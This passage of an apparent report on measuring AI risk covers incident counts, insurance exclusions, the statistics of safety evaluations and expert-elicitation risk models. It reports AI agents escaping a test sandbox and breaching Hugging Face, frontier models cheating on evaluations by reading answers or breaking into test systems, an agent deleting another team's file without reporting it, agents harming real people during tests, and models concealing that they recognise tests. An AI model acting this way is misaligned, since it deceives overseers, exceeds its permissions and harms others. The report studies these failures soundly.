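The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such escapes happen. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need the number of comparable tests that OpenAI and other developers had run. One escape in 10,000 tests would suggest a serious and recurring problem, while one in 10 million would suggest a rare one. Even if the number of tests were known exactly, a rate based on a single event would be very uncertain. The true rate could reasonably be anything from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. The old rate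 also might not apply to the next model, which will be more capable, or to the next sandbox, which will be more secure.

It isn't clear that this was one event. The agents attacked Hugging Face, moved through parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and used login details that other organisations had left exposed online, so one database editor might record a single incident and another might record three or four. The break-in also provides little evidence about ordinary customers' use of AI, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some safeguards off. OpenAI states that the protections on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That claim is plausible, but the incident did not test it.

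Public counts also depend on developers to disclose their models' role in an incident. Hugging Face reported the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had logs and chose to explain what had happened. A criminal gang would not have done so, and a developer that feared lawsuits might disclose only what the law required. In September, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee had to ask the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

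CSIS proposes that NIST build a national database modelled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report hazards voluntarily. This would probably reveal many more near misses. But to calculate rates from the reports, NIST would also need companies to disclose how much people use their models and for what.

### What does the harm cost?

Insurers need answers to the same questions as a risk analyst, and they lose money if their answers are wrong. Suppose the 10,000 ransomware attacks a year in the example, at £40,000 each, are spread over a million small firms. An insurer that covered all the firms would need to collect £400 from each to pay the claims. If AI added 300 attacks a year, the risk would still be easy to insure, because the insurer would only have to charge each firm £12 more.

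Insuring against the extra attacks would be much harder if they came all at once. Suppose that once in a hundred years, an AI agent finds a flaw in software that most small firms use, and this leads to 30,000 attacks in a week. The long-run average is still 300 attacks a year and £12 per firm. But the insurer would have to pay £1.2 billion in one week, and might go bankrupt. It would also have trouble finding out in advance whether such a flaw would turn up once a century or once a decade.

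Insurers worry about AI because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one defect could cause losses at all of them. Insurers also have little information about the businesses they insure. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey quoted by CSIS, most of the 144 respondents based their answers on opinion instead of data, partly because insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI.

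Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover under that wording merely because someone claimed AI was involved. But not every insurer that files for an exclusion will use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to.

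An analysis based on work by the insurance broker Aon compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, insurers covered 13, offered limited cover for nine and excluded 90. Some of these gaps are normal, since injury policies aren't meant to cover patent disputes. But a business that wanted protection against most AI losses would have to buy special cover, which CSIS puts at a maximum of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, much less than the claims it could face.

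These exclusions suggest that insurers, which have a financial reason to estimate AI losses, do not yet think they can. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because an insurer's decision to cover an activity can depend more on whether it knows the odds of a loss than on how safe the activity is.

The losses that have already occurred help little. CSIS lists several to show how widely they vary:

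- 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false information
- $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who imitated its executives with AI
- $110 million that someone has claimed from Google for defamation in its AI search summaries
- $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case

CSIS groups four different kinds of cases under one failure, in which AI confidently produces false content. The Arup case was fraud, the Google figure is a demand that a court may reject, and the Anthropic settlement concerned how the company obtained books. An average of the four would be meaningless. An insurer needs many losses of the same kind, and for most kinds of AI harm, it has few or none.

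For catastrophes, insurers could work from imagined events instead, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (August 2026). They take the idea from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, set up after the attacks of September 2001, through which the US government shares the largest losses from terrorism with private insurers.

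Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual data call, in which officials write a detailed scenario and insurers calculate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into a group of data centres in Virginia, for which the Treasury gives exact coordinates. At about the same time, a cyberattack takes down a large cloud provider, which needs up to a week to restore service. Each insurer works out the claims for property damage, lost business and injured workers under the policies it has sold in the affected area. It then calculates how much it would pay and how much the government would pay.

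All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. Estimated losses in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters, such as the collapse of a financial system or a very large cyberattack. They expect that writing the scenarios would also help officials notice countermeasures, even if the loss estimates were rough.

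They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off further catastrophes, while the terrorism scenarios are local and specific. They answer that much of the damage would be familiar. A cloud provider's failure costs a hospital about the same whether a person or an AI agent caused it, and insurers already know how to estimate that cost. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks and power cuts, but less so for a loss of human control over AI, because that event is hard to describe at all.

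The proposal is also limited because a data call estimates what an event would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is, so a developer would have to find the probability elsewhere. If insurers estimated that an AI-driven attack on cloud providers would cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year for a once-in-a-century event and $10 million a year for a once-in-10,000-years event.

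The spread of AI exclusions could also lead insurers to understate the damage. The terrorism programme works because it requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, so the claims they calculate reflect much of the damage. If most policies excluded AI, an insurer could truthfully report that a devastating AI attack would cost it almost nothing. An AI data call would have to cover the total damage, including losses that victims would bear themselves.

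### Harms that resist counting

Even a good estimate of insured losses would leave out some of the harm from AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US class action, job applicants allege that hiring software discriminated against them. Most people harmed this way never find out, because they see only a rejection email, and only someone who compares thousands of applications can notice a pattern. They are therefore unlikely to report the harm to an incident database or make a claim that an insurer has to pay.

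Researchers can measure part of this by giving a model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often it chooses one over the other. But putting the result on the same scale as other risks causes problems. Suppose a program rejects 2,000 people a year because of their ethnicity, and each loses a one-in-twenty chance of a job worth £30,000. The calculated loss is £1,500 per person, or £3 million in total. A developer that applied the £5 million limit from the ransomware example would therefore find the discrimination acceptable.

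Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, objects to forcing harms to fundamental rights into risk terms in this way. A right is supposed to protect a person even when violating it would cost them little money or bring larger benefits to others. Adding up losses and comparing the total with a limit removes that protection from the start. A more precise estimate would not help, because £3 million might already be an accurate figure for the lost wages.

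A practical argument on the other side is that managers and regulators pay attention to numbers, so they can easily overlook a harm that doesn't have one. A company that has a figure for cyberattacks but only a paragraph on discrimination may spend its safety budget on cyberattacks.

Companies can partly avoid this choice by measuring a harm without pricing it. A developer could publish how often its model treats identical applicants differently and commit to fixing any difference it finds, regardless of the lost wages. The FAA's rule against single failures that cause a catastrophe is similar. This approach works for hiring discrimination because researchers know what equal treatment would look like in a test. It is much harder to apply to slow manipulation of public opinion, because nobody can observe what people would have believed without the AI.

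## How much can safety tests of frontier models show?

Uplift trials need human volunteers and can take months, so developers rely more on tests of the model alone. These tests produce precise scores, such as completing 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The meaning of a score depends on how the testers set up the test, how many runs they made and whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

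### How a test produces a score

Testers start by deciding what to measure. The developer in the ransomware example might want to know whether its model can break into a small firm's network without human help. The developer can't attack real firms, so it builds 50 practice networks, each with a hidden file that the model should only be able to reach by breaking in. If most of the networks have old, well-known flaws, the model will score higher than if they are fully up to date.

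The testers then choose the model's instructions and tools, how much it may reason before acting, and whether its safeguards are on. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document of the international network of AI institutes, says the choice of host also matters because the same model may have materially different abilities when run by different providers.

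Testers usually improve the instructions by trial and error. They need to do this on tasks that are not used for the final score, or they may end up with instructions that work only on the scored tasks. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. That would leave the developer with only 10 to 15 of its 50 networks for the final score.

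A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each task and combine the results. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into any of the networks on each attempt, and it gets ten independent attempts at each. Its expected score depends on the scoring rule:

| What counts towards the score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Every successful attempt, as a share of all attempts | 20% |
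| Every network the model enters at least once | 89% |
| Every network the model enters in most of its attempts | Less than 1% |

The second rule is suited to judging the risk from a gang that can keep trying, and the third to judging whether a firm can depend on the model for its own security checks. Readers can't tell what a score means unless they know which rule was used.

The last step is to calculate the margin of error. If the model tries each of the 50 networks once and gets into 20, it scores 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 to 54 percent. In the earlier example, two companies with equally capable models set their tiers at 30 and 60 percent. This result would put the model below the higher tier, but it wouldn't show whether the model had reached the lower one. With only 15 networks, the margin would grow to about 25 points either way. Repeating the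 test on the same 15 would reduce the effect of chance in each attempt, but the score would still depend on which networks the developer happened to build.

### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

Break-ins happen often enough in a test that the developer can count them. The developer hopes to see no cases of other events, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, but a test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

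If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it could still fail at up to 3,000 of them. One failure in the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.5 percent.

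To support a claim of one failure in a million runs, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure. At a hypothetical $5 per run, these would cost $15 million, and the developer might have to repeat them for the next model. Supporting aviation's figure of one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs. A language model also has no components whose failure rates a developer could use to calculate its overall failure rate instead.

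The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which may not hold for agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Suppose a developer tests 1,024 agents in four such networks and, in the extreme case, either all the agents in a network cheat or none do. If no agent cheats, the test is equivalent to only four independent runs, and the upper bound is 53 percent.

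Testers must also notice every failure. If they miss half, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6 percent. They usually rely on people or AI graders to spot cheating, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both can be unreliable. It instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can record when a model uses one. This makes the count more reliable for those loopholes, but a model may also find others.

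Finally, the runs have to resemble real use. Three million coding exercises would reveal little about an agent that manages a dental practice's email.

### Tests that models outgrow

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had access to tools, so the rise doesn't come from better models alone.

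Safety tests also become too easy as models improve, as ExploitBench did when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. A perfect score can still be enough to trigger safeguards if the hardest tasks are already dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test to measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

METR tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring the length of tasks. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, SuanNi's second-hand summary of METR's report on frontier risks, puts the strongest agents' horizon at more than two full workdays on the current version, Time Horizon 1.1. An agent may still fail half of the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily do two days' work unsupervised. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a much lower figure, about half an hour of a programmer's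 time, for tasks that agents could complete reliably.

The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but testers need tasks longer than the horizon to measure it. To measure a horizon of two workdays, they need many tasks that take experts several days, and they have to find out how long each one takes. If models improve faster than testers can build such tasks, METR's estimate will depend on fewer and fewer tasks, and its margin of error will grow.

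### Tests that measure something else

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to show that their tests are valid, both under test conditions and as a guide to the real world. Cheating is one of the best-documented reasons a test might be invalid.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. In the remaining passes, they had cheated, for example by finding published solutions online or reading the answer from a file in the testing system. Cheating made some models' scores up to five times as high.

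A criminal who attacks a dental practice with ransomware can't look up the solution, so a model that passes a test by finding the answer on the internet may be no use to that criminal. But a model that breaks into the testing system to read the answer has shown some skill at breaking in, though not the skill the testers set out to measure.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites NIST, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. The difference may come partly from the choice of models, tasks and detection methods. NIST warns that its tool can miss cases and that its figures are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

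*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability tests. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent with the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions.

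Testers can also lose sight of what they want to measure when they automate the scoring. A program can easily check whether a model's attack found a hidden file, but not whether it would have gone unnoticed in a real firm. NAAIMES warns that automation encourages testers to measure whatever a machine can score, and advises them to check a sample of the automatic scores against human judgement.

### Abilities that tests miss

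Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while poor instructions or too few attempts can make it look less capable. A model might fail a task because it misunderstood the required format, lacked a tool that any attacker would have, or refused. The best practice document therefore calls for elicitation, a series of experiments to bring out what the model can do. It also links to an AISI study that found higher success rates on hacking tasks when models had larger computing budgets.

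A safety test that allows only a few attempts can miss a rare success. If a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, a tester who allows ten attempts has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed. A gang that lets it try 200 times has a 98 percent chance, if the attempts are independent and the firm doesn't notice them.

A low score is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would. They can't be certain they did, because someone may later find better instructions or connect the model to a better tool. Even OpenAI, which knew more about its unreleased model than any outsider, underestimated it before the Hugging Face break-in.

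### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a possible test will look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test for misalignment. This doesn't establish that the model behaved differently as a result. The figure's significance also depends on how often the model considers this possibility during ordinary work. If it almost always does, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour in use, at least until it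 can tell the two apart.

Testers could try to avoid the problem by looking only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If it showed suspicion in 96 percent of runs, that would leave 40 of every 1,000. Even if the model failed in none of those 40, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 runs without a failure.

Even in those 40 runs, the model may have suspected a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier AISI testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. NAAIMES advises testers to report any awareness a model expresses, but considers measuring unexpressed awareness an open research problem.

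More realistic tests might arouse less suspicion, but they carry their own risks. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used it to take sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It has since resumed most of its testing. Restricting internet access makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic.

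### A public ranking of how often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios, and each model's score is its average cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

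Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

Gray Swan's benchmark is quantitative. Gray Swan tests every model on the same scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train models on the answers. This also means a business can't check how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

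The ranking shows that some leading models cheat far more than others in these scenarios, but it is much less informative about small differences. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so a model makes at least 125 runs. In exactly 125 runs, one instance of cheating would give a rate of 0.8 percent, and even no cheating would support only a claim that the true rate is below 2.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. It clearly cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the evidence that Astra cheats less than Opus is weaker.

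What counts as cheating also depends on the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test "your ability". The model used a chess program it found on the computer in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. With so few games, the true rate of use could still be as high as 45 percent, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. This is only partly reassuring, because customers also write vague instructions.

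A cheating rate measured in agents working alone may not apply to teams. Vaid studied agents that rarely cheated alone and found that 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When the agents later moved to a new problem with no record of others' work, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

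Cheating rates also measure only one kind of safety. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models are among the most resistant to this attack, although they cheat more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Using the cheating rate as a pass mark would require choosing an acceptable value. One option is to copy what the better companies already achieve. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly proposes a minimum standard for safeguards made up entirely of defences that developers already use. A comparable rule for cheating might set the limit at 5 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on its measured rate of 4.1 percent but fail if the rule applied to the top of its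 confidence interval, 7.8 percent.

A model that met a limit of 5 percent would be close to its best competitors, but its cheating might still do serious harm. A business that gave agents 10,000 tasks a day could expect up to 500 cheats a day at that limit, if its tasks were like Gray Swan's. The business might accept this if the agents only skipped a formatting check, but it would probably turn them off within a week if they deleted other teams' files. The FAA's limits depend on severity, and Gray Swan's average can't be used to set limits of that kind because it doesn't separate serious cheats from trivial ones.

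### What the international guidance leaves open

The best practice document of July 2026 addresses several of these problems. It advises testers to write down their aims and methods before collecting data, define what they are measuring, and avoid tests that have become too easy for models. It also advises them to repeat each task, report margins of error, and check the records of runs for signs of cheating. If laboratories followed this advice, their results would be much easier to compare.

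But the document covers only automated tests that others have already built, mainly tests of ability. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of uplift, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Gray Swan's cheating test is outside its scope both because it tests agents and because it measures how likely they are to cheat. Many of the practices would still apply to that test, and the document refers readers to other guidance on agents.

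Interpreting results is also outside the scope of NAAIMES. It doesn't say what margin of error is small enough or what score should cause concern, and it leaves testers to choose the number of runs by balancing precision against cost. It also doesn't settle which checks matter most for testers with little money, or whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

The network's members have started to address some of the gaps. The AI Security Institute lists companion papers by Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems, by Canada's on what testers should disclose, and by France's on what to prioritize when resources are short. Testing whole systems matters because a test of the model alone would miss what it can do once a customer, such as the software firm in the earlier example, connects it to email. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next.

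### What imperfect tests can still do

Testers need far less evidence to find a fault than to prove a model safe. One confirmed escape is enough to show that a model can escape. With a failure rate of 0.2 percent, 1,000 independent runs would include at least one failure about 86 percent of the time, but 1,000 clean runs can't rule out that rate.

AISI's test results help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute also measures progress by repeating the same kind of attack on successive models. Between model generations, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This doesn't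 measure how likely a criminal is to succeed, and the testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but a 40-fold increase is hard to attribute to a small difference in method.

Tests can also rank models when the differences are large. FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A business choosing between these models can use that result without knowing an exact failure rate.

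Rankings are less reliable when an error affects some models more than others. Suppose one model passes 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but only 10 percent without cheating, while another passes 40 percent and never cheats. The first would rank higher even though the second passes four times as many tasks without cheating. Evaluation awareness could distort a safety ranking in the same way, by favouring the model that is best at recognising a test.

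## Can the probability of harm from an AI model be calculated?

Researchers can calculate the probability of some kinds of harm, but only roughly. Criminals attack small firms with ransomware every year, so researchers can start from past cases and estimate how much an AI model would change the numbers. They have no such record for an AI system that permanently escapes human control. For both kinds of harm, they need a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step.

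### From steps to losses

Here is a simple risk model for ransomware, with invented figures. There are 100 criminal groups, and each makes 10 attempts a year. To succeed, a group has to get into a firm's network, reach the machines that hold the files, and encrypt the files before anyone stops it. The chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each assumes that the previous step worked. A successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is:

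100 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) × $200,000 = $12 million a year

Now suppose an AI model raises the three chances to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4:

100 × 10 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) × $200,000 = $24 million a year

Each chance rose by only ten percentage points, but the loss doubled because the increases multiply. Someone who tested the model's effect on one step at a time could easily miss this.

A real analyst would not know any of these six numbers exactly. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that each one lies within a range:

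| Quantity, with AI | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Chance of reaching the files | 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| Chance of encrypting them | 0.4 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 |

The loss would be just under $1 million a year if every number were at the bottom of its range, and $648 million if every number were at the top. If the six errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the annual loss has about a 90 percent chance of being between $6 million and $97 million. A developer with a limit of $50 million would be well under it on the best guess, but would still have roughly a one in five chance of exceeding it.

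The errors may not be independent. An analyst who overrates criminals' skill at getting into a network will probably overrate their skill at the later steps too. In that case, the true loss could be near the bottom of the wider range.

The comparison between the two cases is somewhat more reliable than either total. If there are 200 groups, the losses with and without AI both double, and the loss with AI is still twice the loss without it. But even if the analyst knew everything except the three chances with AI, the loss with AI could plausibly be anywhere from $12 million, the same as without AI, to $48 million.

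### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, published a six-step method for building such risk models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in detail.

First, analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. The analysts favour common past attacks and drop implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence contractor.

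Second, they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They divide the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. More detail does not always improve the estimate. A specialist can draw on general experience to estimate whether a gang will get into a network, but will probably forget some of the routes when estimating each one separately.

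Third, they set a baseline for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. They take figures from police, security companies and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he read carefully, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

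Fourth, they link each uncertain factor to a benchmark whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. For cyber attacks they used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

Fifth, specialists estimate how AI would change each factor. The basic question is how likely a gang would be to complete this step using an AI model that could reliably do this task and all the easier ones but usually failed at harder ones. Each specialist gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again individually. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists when data are scarce. Nuclear regulators also use it.

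Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It picks one specialist at random, draws a value for each factor from that person's ranges, multiplies the values and records the loss. After many repetitions, the recorded losses show how likely each size of loss is. Each repetition uses only one specialist's answers because a person who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing answers from different people would hide this.

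For an attack in which every step is necessary, the chance of success in each draw is:

P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

B stands for the AI model's result on the benchmark, and the vertical bar means "given". Once specialists have provided the probabilities for several values of B, a developer can test a new model and look up an estimate without consulting them again.

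### The Cybench pilot

The team had already tried the elicitation on a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has used tailored emails to get into a very large US company. The step is to create and install working malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25 percent chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

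The researchers invited 20 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and research labs. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The average estimate among the rest was 30 to 35 percent with the best models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

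Those averages hide a split between the specialists' two discussion groups. One of the tasks had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The three remaining specialists in one group put the criminals' chance at 55 to 60 percent if an AI model could solve that task, while both specialists in the other group put it at 33 percent. The first group reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so such a model would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malicious software involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well.

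Each group settled on its own view during the discussion, so part of the gap may come from who happened to be in which group. But the disagreement is also useful, because everyone was looking at the same tasks and disagreed about how well a puzzle represents a crime, not about what AI models can do. More puzzles would not settle that, so Murray and colleagues recommend more uplift studies instead.

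### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was the first to test the full method. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals missile designs. In one, which is close to the example used throughout, a gang of about ten people locks the files of firms with 75 to 250 employees and demands around $100,000.

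The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. These nine estimated only the small-firm ransomware scenario, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each person, followed by a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then reviewed its estimates for implausible ones.

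The human specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline for the same factor. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Some specialists consistently gave wide ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, as might be expected if they were allowing for being wrong, but others hardly did so at all.

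The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison of people and experts simulated by an AI model. The model's estimates of the chance of completing a step were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied. If the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. In some of the actual results, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

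In the risk models, expected losses were higher for seven of the nine scenarios when criminals used the best AI models of autumn 2025. The researchers had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this result is weak evidence about what share of all cyber attacks AI makes worse.

In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. The simulated experts gave a reason, which was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall comes from how the averages were calculated. For quantities without a natural maximum, the researchers fitted a curve whose average is:

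(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, which can lower the calculated risk even when the expert expects a typical attack to do more damage. In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $500,000 to $10 million, with an average of about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $800,000 to $2 million. The average falls by almost half, to about $1.3 million, because the narrower range leaves out the rare, very expensive attacks.

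Turning a benchmark score into an input also required rough approximations. The best AI system on BountyBench had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers treated it as able to find the 14 easiest, although it had found only two of those.

The risk models also assume that criminals have full access to an AI model's abilities, without safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Estimated losses were much higher again for an AI model that can do every benchmark task. Those results may now be more relevant, because AI models have improved a great deal since the estimates were made, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a different hacking test.

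Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for setting priorities, such as deciding which step of an attack defenders should make harder. That seems right, given how far apart the human and simulated totals were.

### Bands instead of exact figures

SaferAI's analysts start from attacks that criminals already carry out, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system. It adapts a method that the nuclear and aerospace industries use to trace possible accidents through fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors who use the adapted version systematically examine the system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They consider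 what could go wrong both because the system is good at something and because it is bad at it. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the features that make them possible.

This could reveal dangers that a list of known attacks would miss. For example, an AI agent that manages a dental practice's email might send one patient's records to another with no criminal involved.

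To estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario, the assessors multiply three probabilities, as Murray and colleagues summarise the method:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

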